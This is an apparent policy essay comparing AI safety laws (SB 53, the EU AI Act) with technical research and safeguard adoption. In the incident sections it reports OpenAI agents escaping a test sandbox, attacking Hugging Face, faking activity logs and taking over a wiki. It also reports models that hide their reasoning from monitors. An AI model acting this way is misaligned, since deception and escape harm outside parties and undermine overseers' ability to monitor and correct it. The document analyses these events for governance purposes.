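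The rule also affects private companies that sell to the government. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules compulsory by 7 December 2026. A cloud company could avoid them by giving up its federal customers, but few would want to.

### Finding flaws faster than anyone fixes them

Anderson's paper contains a calculation that has become more relevant with AI. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, and it takes a billion hours of testing on average to find any particular one. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds one bug. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but that is only 1 percent of them, so the defender has probably missed the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, which would take about 100 million hours.)

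If AI gave both sides a hundred times as many hours, the defender would find 63 percent of the bugs, but the attacker would find 100 bugs, about 37 of which the defender would have missed. Finding bugs also doesn't help until someone fixes them. The defender would have about 630,000 to deal with, and Anderson joked that Microsoft would have stopped reading the defender's messages long before that.

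Something similar is now happening to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. Anthropic has used its model Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. A message on the mailing list of Openwall (2026), a security project, recorded Anthropic's counts in May, and Anthropic (2026) published new ones in November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
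|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers are patching a larger share than before, but the number of unpatched flaws has almost tripled. Most findings have not reached a maintainer. By November the model had produced 37,966 candidates, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. In May, Anthropic said that human review was limiting the pace. It has since sent many reports without outside review, and these may include false alarms. The November total excludes duplicates and withdrawn findings.

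VulnCheck, a security company, doubts that the findings are as reliable as Anthropic claims. Five months into the project, it counted 202 fixed findings in Anthropic's public ledger, far fewer than the dashboard's total, and found more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. Of five flaws that the model reported in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, only one was a real vulnerability. Some unpatched reports therefore need no patch, but maintainers still have to take time to check them.

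Large companies are coping better. According to Anthropic, a recent release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies can pay engineers to do the work, while a volunteer may have only a few evenings a week.

AI can also write patches, but that may not remove the bottleneck. In *After Cheap Discovery*, Sistany (2026) argues that most of the cost comes after a patch is written, when engineers check that it breaks nothing else, adapt it for older versions and persuade customers to install it. He acknowledges that no published breakdown of costs settles the question. He also expects the unfixed flaws to be worse than average, because companies fix the cheapest ones first, and flaws in a product's basic design are expensive to repair and valuable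 to attackers.

Organisations that only have to install finished patches are falling behind too. Sistany cites Verizon's finding that they fully fixed 26 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. Over the same period, the number of cases to deal with rose by 78 percent, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. If the two percentages apply to those cases, organisations fixed more in 2025 than in 2024, about 137 million compared with 112 million. Tenable also notes that the number of listed flaws needing a patch grew by nearly 50 percent.

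### The Cyber Resilience Act and the problem of not looking

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. These duties cover products already on the market. The requirements to handle and fix flaws do not apply until 11 December 2027.

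Under this law, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in its own product and decides not to fix it therefore has no duty to report the flaw until someone exploits it. A stricter law could require companies to act on every serious flaw they know about, but Sistany, drawing on the security researcher Eric Rescorla, calls such a duty a tax on looking, because the cheapest way to comply would be to search less. Holden Karnofsky described a similar pressure on AI developers, whose own tests can trigger expensive safeguards.

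CISA's new directive avoids this problem for federal agencies. A deadline can start when an agency's own records show a flaw, even if nobody has exploited it. Automated systems send those records to CISA, so CISA would notice if an agency stopped looking for flaws. Software manufacturers and AI developers send no such records to any authority. Outside evaluators with permanent access to an AI developer's systems could supply something similar, provided they see the test results before the developer decides which ones to share.

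### Which of these pressures reach AI developers

Lowering the cost of a security measure helped most when something else was also pushing people to adopt it. Site owners wanted free certificates because browsers were about to penalise sites without one, but almost no one used free multi-factor login until Microsoft switched it on. Research that halves the cost of monitoring an AI model could likewise lead to wide adoption or almost none. Memory-safe languages needed less of a push because they saved Google money, and some safety techniques will also save AI developers money.

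AI developers could make safeguards the default internally. For example, a central engineering team could attach a monitor to every training run and test, so that anyone who wanted to work without one would have to ask. Under such a rule, someone at OpenAI would have had to decide to leave the July 2026 cybersecurity tests unmonitored. Defaults like this prevent neglect with little effort, but they would do little at a company that has decided against the safeguard.

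Dominant platforms drove most of the adoption of multi-factor login and web encryption, but their counterpart in AI is harder to find. The closest are the cloud companies that rent computing power to AI developers, which could require certain safeguards in their contracts. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in frontier developers, and some of these cloud companies build competing models. Each would also risk losing one of a few enormous customers, whereas Chrome could put a warning on millions of small websites without fearing the loss of any of them. And a cloud company can't check whether a customer is monitoring its models as easily as a browser can check whether a website uses encryption.

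Frontier developers can act as platforms for the businesses that build on their models, for example by leaving misuse filters on unless a customer has a good reason to remove them. Such defaults protect against what customers do, but not against problems that arise during the developer's own training and tests.

Large customers are a more promising source of pressure. The US government could set conditions for the AI it buys, as FedRAMP does for cloud services, and those conditions could include safeguards that protect people other than the buyer. However, customers do not always want more restrictions. The government used its buying power against Anthropic when the company insisted on limits on the use of its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

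Multi-factor login and web encryption reached hundreds of millions of people without a general law, which gives governance sceptics some support. Their history gives less support to the idea that good techniques spread by themselves, because in both cases adoption rose sharply after a company with power over the adopters changed a setting, issued a warning or refused access to those who did not comply. Microsoft, for example, can lock customers out of its cloud service until they set up a second login step. Nobody outside government has comparable power over a frontier developer, except perhaps the companies that supply its chips and computing power, and they would lose some of their largest sales by using it.

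## What the first AI laws changed in developers' practice

California and the European Union have begun to compel frontier AI developers to act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could investigate and fine them only from 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The EU has postponed other parts of the Act, including its rules for high-risk AI systems, which now start in December 2027 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

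A law can change what a developer publishes, what it tells the government, or how it trains, tests and monitors its models. The table compares practice before and after three legal duties.

| Duty | Start | Practice before | Known changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | EU: August 2025; California: January 2026 | Major developers published frameworks voluntarily | Breaking a framework can bring a fine; Anthropic wrote a separate one for compliance |
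| Mark AI-generated content | EU and California: August 2026 | Several companies marked images and audio; Google marked text | More than 180 organisations signed an EU code |
| Report serious incidents | EU: August 2025; California: January 2026 | Developers chose what to disclose | California opened a reporting portal, but officials said the Hugging Face attack was not reportable |

### Safety frameworks with legal force

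The main duties in California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must cover ten topics, including outside assessments and the risks of using models internally. But the law "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to a California State Assembly analysis, so a developer can comply by describing a weak approach.

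Major developers already published frameworks before SB 53, as the legislature noted in the law itself. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, said the law would formalise practices that many frontier developers already followed.

Developers now break the law if they violate their own safety frameworks. When xAI released a coding model in August 2025 that gave dishonest answers more often than the company's week-old framework allowed, it risked only criticism, but the same decision today could bring a fine.

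The first public allegation of a breach came in February 2026, when the Midas Project said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. OpenAI's defence was that its framework's wording was ambiguous, which suggests that vague frameworks are safer for a company than precise ones.

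SB 53 also requires developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether developers now test their internal models more or only summarize work they were already doing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", Mission Local reported.

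In the EU, developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. The Commission says that most of the relevant companies have signed a code of practice on how to meet their duties, and that its AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with them to improve how they assess and reduce risks. These talks may have changed how some companies test their models, but the Commission's description gives no example.

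The clearest evidence about monitoring is discouraging. OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests without the monitors it used elsewhere, after SB 53 had been in force for six months and the EU duties for eleven. SB 53 required OpenAI's framework to address the risk that a model used internally would get around oversight, but it did not require OpenAI to run a monitor.

### Anthropic's compliance document

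Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, as well as the protection of model weights. Anthropic's better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

The Midas Project objects that the compliance document is "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy. Gallagher writes that the compliance document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic is therefore legally bound only by vague commitments, not by its detailed ones. She expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance, because the company designed the document's commitments to be easy to meet.

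Anthropic describes the voluntary policy as its view of what best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. There is a reasonable case for keeping this policy separate from the binding document, because a company that can be fined for breaking a promise may leave experimental promises out of a binding document but still make them in a voluntary one.

Anthropic also wrote that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices as competition intensified. The law gives less protection to commitments about safety itself. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The promise was in its voluntary policy, so the law didn't require Anthropic to publish its reasons, though it did. If the promise had been in the compliance document, SB 53 would still have let Anthropic remove it, provided that the company published the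 change and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking a promise but not for making a weak one. A company can therefore avoid fines at no cost by promising less, without making its models any safer.

### Marks on AI-generated content

Marking AI output changes the product itself. Since 2 August 2026, EU rules have required machine-readable marks on AI-generated content and visible labels on deepfakes, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). California postponed its marking law from January to August 2026. That law covers images, video and audio but not text.

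Many companies had marked images and audio before any law required it, as the White House study found. The EU rules could change practice more for text, because Google watermarked Gemini's answers but OpenAI had not released its own text watermark.

More than 180 organisations have signed the EU's code on marking AI content. By signing, they promised to mark their content, but we can't tell from the number of signatories how many already did. Nobody appears to have published a count of marked content from before and after August. If a company provides a detector, anyone could make such a count fairly easily by generating a thousand images and checking them. Marks help people recognise AI content, but they do little to prevent misalignment.

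### Incidents that fell outside the reporting rules

SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
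- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

An official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". The law's exclusion for tests covers only deception, and only when the test is designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is wrong that the law excludes that kind of test. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, so the state could have argued that the attack belonged in the fourth category, but it would also have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk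 of a catastrophe.

OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily, as it could have done before SB 53 existed. The law did not cover the takeover of a German wiki by OpenAI's agents either.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. The company wants developers to be required to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law would then require a safeguard as well as a document. OpenAI had just adopted similar monitoring, so the amendment would cost it little and would stop rivals from saving money by not monitoring. Its proposed definition of an incident is still narrow, covering only conduct that could both bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That might exclude the takeover of a disused wiki.

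State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this and had an interest in being proved right. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required yearly outside audits, but an annual audit might have missed a gap in monitoring that affected one set of tests.

### Penalties and the first cases

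The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it, according to McGuireWoods (2025). That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that the framework duty covers. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing, which is about $1 million every eight minutes.

If a developer had to delay a new model by a week to follow its framework, and the model would bring in $10 million a day, compliance would cost $70 million. The fine alone would not justify that cost unless a court counted at least 70 violations. A lawsuit could do more damage than the fine, though, especially to a company trying to sell shares or win cautious customers.

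The EU's penalties are much larger. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, 3 percent of annual turnover would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also demand access to a model, order its developer to reduce the model's risks, or have the model withdrawn from the European market.

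The Commission has so far used only the mildest of these powers on the two companies. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their escaped agents, which Euronews covered in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or January. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

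*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act, which exempts research, applies to these incidents. The Commission might treat them as a failure to assess risks properly. But if the exemption covers internal tests, the EU's strongest powers won't apply to the tests in which the agents escaped. The AI Office may also have too few people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found its projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise these models by 2030.

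California Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. He was already building an AI accountability programme in February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), but his xAI investigation at the time concerned sexual images, not catastrophic risk.

### Do mandates fail, or do these require too little?

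These laws have visibly changed developers' documents and contacts with regulators, but there is little sign that they have changed training, testing or monitoring. A governance sceptic could conclude that mandates do not work on AI. California's legislators defined a critical incident in 2025, and within a year officials judged that the best-known AI accident fell outside the definition. More detailed rules might go out of date even faster. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, has argued that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher reports that Ball considers SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules arguably a strength.

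Others conclude that these mandates require too little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on the media, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law amounts to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

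The evidence fits this second explanation better. Neither law requires developers to run a particular safeguard during internal tests, so their record can't show that such a requirement would fail. Sceptics also doubt that strong rules will pass, and they have better evidence for this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. To deal with outdated rules, Gallagher suggests a model from financial accounting, in which an expert body writes the standards under a regulator's supervision, though a legislature would still have to create that body.

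### Why it is early to judge

SB 53 is less than a year old, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers for four months. Companies may take both laws more seriously after the first large penalty.

Comparing developers' practice before and after the laws took effect can also mislead. Developers may have written their early frameworks partly because they expected legislation, just as carmakers installed seat belts while states were passing belt laws. The comparison would then miss some of the laws' effect. It could also give the laws too much credit for what happened in August 2026. The EU's powers took effect two weeks after OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face and 16 days before OpenAI's deadline for wider monitoring. Constantin attributes OpenAI's rewriting of its safety rules to the attack, but the company also knew that the Commission could now fine it.

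There is no good comparison group either, because the leading American developers are subject to both laws. Mistral, which is based in France, had the lowest score in the AI Safety Index ten months after the EU duties began. That is a bad sign for the duties' effectiveness, but the index uses evidence from before the Commission could enforce them.

Beyond any direct change to safeguards, SB 53 has the more modest purpose of producing evidence for later laws, according to Singer and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*. They note that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. California still has to settle basic questions, such as how much detail a framework needs and how officials should sort incident reports. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised information each year about the incidents that developers report.

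## Does the value of technical research depend on governance?

The first AI laws changed developers' documents more than their safeguards, so their record does not show how much a stronger law would add to what researchers can achieve without one. A hypothetical example can at least separate the law's contribution from the researchers'.

### Three developers and one technique

Suppose three developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A safety technique would cut a developer's chance to 2 percent, but it uses part of the developer's computing power. The careful developer will give up to 15 percent of its computing power for the technique, the moderate one up to 5 percent and the reckless one up to 1 percent.

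Without the technique, the chance that all three avoid a catastrophe is 0.9³, or 72.9 percent, so the total risk is 27.1 percent. The same kind of calculation gives the other results:

| Situation | Who uses the technique | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has invented the technique | No one | 27.1% |
| It costs 10%, with no law | The careful developer | 20.6% |
| It costs 4%, with no law | The careful and moderate developers | 13.6% |
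| A law requires it | All three | 5.9% |

Technical research reduces the risk here even if no law passes. Inventing a technique that costs 10 percent to use cuts the risk by 6.5 percentage points, and lowering that cost to 4 percent cuts it by another 7.1. A law would then cut it by a further 7.7, because it would also apply to the reckless developer. A law can't make developers use a technique that nobody has invented, though legislators could still order them to slow down or stop.

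Now suppose the technique exists at a cost of 10 percent, and a funder can pay either for research to lower the cost to 4 percent or for a campaign to make the technique compulsory. If both were sure to succeed, the campaign would be the better choice, since it would remove 14.7 points of risk and the research only 7.1. The order changes if the campaign is likely to fail. With a 30 percent chance of success, it removes 4.4 points on average, and it matches the research only at about 48 percent. A governance sceptic who thinks the chance is far lower would be right to pay for the research. (If the research had only an even chance of working, the campaign would need just 24 percent.)

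Making a technique cheaper is partly a substitute for a law. Once all three developers have to use the technique, lowering its cost saves them money but does not make anyone safer. Making the technique more effective, however, is worth more with a law than without one. Suppose researchers reduce the chance that a developer using it causes a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. The total risk falls by 0.8 percentage points if only the careful developer uses the technique, and by 2.9 points if all three do.

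### How cheap a technique has to be

Some people expect developers to adopt safety techniques voluntarily when doing so takes little extra effort. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of rough notes by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen on what a responsible company in the lead should do, makes adoption depend on the alignment tax, which is the extra resources or lost performance that alignment requires. If the tax is low enough, the leader can share its solution and competitors will use it. If the tax stays high, competitors that are racing hard will refuse, and the leader then has to outrace them, stop them through regulation, or sabotage them.

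Whether a technique is cheap enough for every developer to use voluntarily depends on the least careful developer. In the example, the reckless developer still wouldn't use it at a cost of 4 percent. At 1 percent, every developer would use it, and a law requiring it would make no difference. Real developers are less predictable. Most of the companies in the AI Safety Index have not published a whistleblower policy, which costs almost nothing, and few of Microsoft's business customers used multi-factor login when it was free but optional.

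The tax may also be impossible to eliminate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a carmaker that spends nothing on safety can't build a safe car, and that it is probably just as impossible to align a superintelligence while developing it at the maximum possible speed. He expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to repeat some training runs with a different design, which he thinks will probably take more than a year in total.

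If Kokotajlo is right, no developer with a lead of a few months could bear the whole safety tax alone. Techniques with a low tax might still spread and prevent many accidents with current models. His argument concerns much more capable systems, and nobody has yet measured the tax on those.

### The case that political will is the bottleneck

*The bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 forum post, argues that the best practices already exist but nobody is applying or enforcing them. It estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers in the world have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. Only one of the 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI mentioned "takeover". The post concludes that additional effort does more good in advocacy than in research. Its author runs a think tank that does this kind of advocacy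 and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

Stelling and colleagues' scores for safety frameworks support the claim that existing safety practices go unused, since the typical company could triple its score by copying what its competitors already do. But some necessary techniques don't exist yet. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI described unreleased models that hide their reasoning from monitors, and even a determined government could not fix that by requiring more monitors.

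The post also reports that AI safety in the United States has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The count covered people who work on AI governance and left out technical alignment researchers. The ratio may be a reason for think tanks to write fewer papers and meet more politicians, but it doesn't measure the balance between technical work and governance.

Greenblatt has estimated how much the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, depends on political will. He put the risk at 7 percent under Plan A, which has strong international cooperation, and 75 percent under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. These estimates are one researcher's judgement, and there are no past AI takeovers to check them against.

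Greenblatt has since become less optimistic about Plan A. He is one of six authors of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that the authors' estimates of takeover risk under Plan A range from 19 to 30 percent, so Greenblatt's must now be at least 19. The plans' definitions have changed somewhat since his original post. Under Plan D, the race that most resembles the present, his estimate is 45 percent and Kokotajlo's is 90.

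Eli Lifland, another co-author, compared the plans in a supplement. The table gives his estimates of the takeover risk if the United States attempts each plan starting in early 2029, and the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is.

| Plan | What happens | Takeover risk | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify | 28% | 3–15% |
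| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and uses the lead for safety work | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | US regulation buys time, without sabotage | 55% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company uses part of its lead for safety work, without regulation | 60% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed but spend at least 1% of their resources on safety | 75% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. Taken at face value, they only partly support the advocates. An agreement with China makes the largest difference, but a company that voluntarily uses up part of its lead reduces the risk by 15 points compared with Plan D. Adding domestic regulation reduces it by only 5 more points.

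In these estimates, political will also reduces risk largely by making more technical research possible. People do about 200 researcher-years of safety work before AI becomes capable of a takeover under Plan D, compared with about a million under Plan A, which also gives them 200,000 times as much computing power. If all that research failed, Plan A would have achieved little beyond a long pause. 80,000 Hours notes that the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. But the authors doubt that a permanent halt would hold, and think even a well-run one would plausibly collapse into another race within about a decade.

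These estimates can also help compare the two uses of money. If campaigners make Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan D one point less likely, the overall risk falls by 0.47 points (0.01 × 47), by Lifland's figures. If researchers instead cut the risk under Plan D from 75 to 74 percent, the overall risk falls by between 0.25 and 0.5 points, depending on how likely Plan D is. The benefits are similar, so the choice depends on which change is easier to bring about, which the table doesn't show.

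In his original post, Greenblatt wrote that efforts should mainly go towards improving how Plans C and D turn out, not that everyone should turn to politics. He emphasised the role of companies' staff and leaders.

### The argument that safety research backfires

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* claims that technical work without governance can do harm. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction.) The argument has four premises:

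1. Developers with more capable AI improve it faster than developers with less capable AI.
2. Cautious developers improve their AI more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless developers are more likely to kill everyone.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious developers adopt more of the safeguards that outside researchers recommend than reckless ones do.

If all four are true, each new safeguard helps the reckless developers pull ahead. They then attract more investment and use their better models to build the next ones, so the gap widens. The post compares this with a world in which both safety research and policy are weak. Cautious developers there use only the few safeguards they have designed themselves. Those safeguards slow them only slightly, so they can still compete for the lead. The best outcome combines strong research with rules that slow everyone down.

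The scorecards support the fourth premise, because companies differ widely in how many safety measures they use. The third premise is plausible almost by definition. The first is less certain because advances spread to competitors, but a leading company whose AI does much of its research could well widen its lead.

The weakest premise is that caution makes developers slower, though the post gives several reasons to believe it. Safety work uses computing power, and a model that fails a check may need retraining. Investors may prefer companies that spend their money on capabilities. A cautious company may also refuse profitable contracts, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the US government.

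So far, however, safety measures have not pushed cautious companies out of the lead. The post concedes that the top developers have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the three best grades in the AI Safety Index, and all three are at the frontier. This may be partly because rich companies can afford more safety work, but it still suggests that existing safeguards are not a serious handicap.

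Carelessness can also slow developers down. OpenAI paused some of its most important training twice in 2026 after its agents escaped. The post addresses this objection by arguing that a more advanced misaligned AI might stay hidden until it was too late to go back. That is a good reason not to rely on accidents to hold back reckless developers in future, but it does not show that safeguards slow cautious developers by much.

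Even if caution does slow developers down, the total risk rises only if the resulting harm outweighs the safeguard's benefit. In the three-developer example, the total risk falls from 27.1 to 20.6 percent when the careful developer uses the technique. If the other two responded by taking more risks, each one's chance of causing a catastrophe would have to rise from 10 to about 13.8 percent to cancel the benefit. If the technique were cheap enough for the moderate developer to use as well, the reckless one's chance would have to rise to 24 percent. In Gan's race model, where companies do speed up when safety research improves, the extra speed cancelled at most about a third of the benefit.

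The argument could become stronger if safeguards put the companies that use them at a greater disadvantage. For example, Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period before a new model helps build the next one. A company that adopted this waiting period alone might fall behind its competitors.

A technique that takes almost no extra time or money doesn't slow developers down, so the backfire argument supports developing cheaper techniques as much as it supports paying for more advocacy. The post accepts that cheaper safety tests would weaken its case, unless investors avoided cautious companies anyway. It recommends spending more on lobbying and policy, ideally without cutting research budgets.

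### Research that makes laws possible

Technical researchers can also build what governments need in order to regulate. *Building technology to drive AI governance* is an essay by Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, which develops tools for examining AI systems. Steinhardt agrees with critics of purely technical work that safety efforts inside a company depend on its leaders' priorities. But he thinks engineers who move into politics give up their main advantage and enter a field crowded with experienced operators. He recommends that they instead work on measuring AI systems and making oversight cheaper.

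His examples come from other industries. Oil and gas companies leaked huge amounts of methane until infrared cameras on satellites could trace the leaks to particular sites, and the European Union then set satellite-verified standards for imported fuel. American fuel-economy rules needed a machine that could test every car under the same conditions. Cheap pasteurisation made safe milk normal before governments required it.

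AI has no equivalent of the fuel-economy test. Under California's law and the EU's, developers are expected to evaluate their models, but they largely decide how, which makes the results hard to compare. Good testing is also expensive, and METR often spends months of staff time on a single set of tests. Companies are reluctant to show outsiders their model weights and training data, and Steinhardt suggests secure hardware that would let auditors run their tests without being able to copy anything.

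Such tools can be very valuable once there is a law to enforce. Suppose a law requires all three developers in the example to use the technique at a cost of 10 percent, but inspectors can't tell who is using it. If the moderate and reckless developers only pretend to comply, the total risk stays at 20.6 percent. A reliable test would reduce it to 5.9 percent. Without the law, the same test would reduce the risk only if customers, investors or insurers acted on the results, as car buyers seem to have done with crash ratings.

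International agreements need verification even more, because neither side trusts the other. In the AI 2040 team's sketch of Plan C, talks between the United States and China fail because China insists on checking compliance itself and the United States won't admit Chinese inspectors to its data centres. Devices that confirm what a data centre is doing without revealing anything else might break such a deadlock. 80,000 Hours reports estimates that 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that verification hardware would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new one. These estimates come from people who favour this kind of verification, which no rival governments have yet tried on this scale. Kokotajlo wants companies to set up divisions now to build these devices.

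Measurement alone does not make anyone act on the results. Steinhardt believes that voters and policymakers already want to regulate AI but lack the tools, whereas *The bottleneck is political will, not research* holds that most policymakers have not considered the worst risks. The failure of the most demanding state bills suggests that a lack of tools is not the only obstacle. But lawmakers who hesitate because a rule looks expensive or impossible to enforce may change their minds when researchers solve those problems. Congress required airbags in every car after carmakers had proved that they worked.

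The newsletter Import AI endorsed the essay's general thesis. Its author has built teams at Anthropic to measure AI systems and their effects, and Steinhardt also works in the field he recommends, so their enthusiasm is weaker evidence than the examples from other industries. But Steinhardt picked those examples, and they are all successes. A fair test would also count harms that scientists measured accurately for decades while governments did little.

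### What a sceptic should work on

A governance sceptic can accept most of these points and still favour technical work, by choosing techniques that need little money or goodwill. *Ten people on the inside* advises researchers to work now on safety techniques that a company can use on a low budget, and says this is an important part of why Redwood researches AI control. This is a better reply than the claim that good techniques spread by themselves, because it accepts that adoption is a problem and favours techniques that companies could use anyway.

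The choice can favour a weaker technique over a stronger one. Suppose researchers in the example could develop a technique that only halves a developer's risk, from 10 to 5 percent, but costs just 0.5 percent of its computing power. Without a law, all three developers would use it:

| Technique available | Total risk without a law | Total risk if a law requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (2% risk left, costs 10%) | 20.6% | 5.9% |
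| Weak (5% risk left, costs 0.5%) | 14.3% | 14.3% |

Someone should develop the strong technique if they expect a law and the weak one if they don't. If both existed and there were no law, the careful developer would choose the strong one and the others would choose the weak one, for a total risk of 11.6 percent. People who agree about the technology can therefore disagree about what to research because their political forecasts differ.

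A sceptic who follows this advice assumes that techniques that need few resources will be good enough. That may be true of models that people can still supervise, but Kokotajlo expects the systems after them to need long delays, which no such technique can replace. The sceptic also assumes that someone at each company will do the work. Under Plan D, a company devotes at least 1 percent of its resources to safety, which might be enough for a small team to run a monitor that others have designed. Under Plan E, it devotes less and may have no such team. Greenblatt's advice for Plan E is to concentrate on increasing political will.
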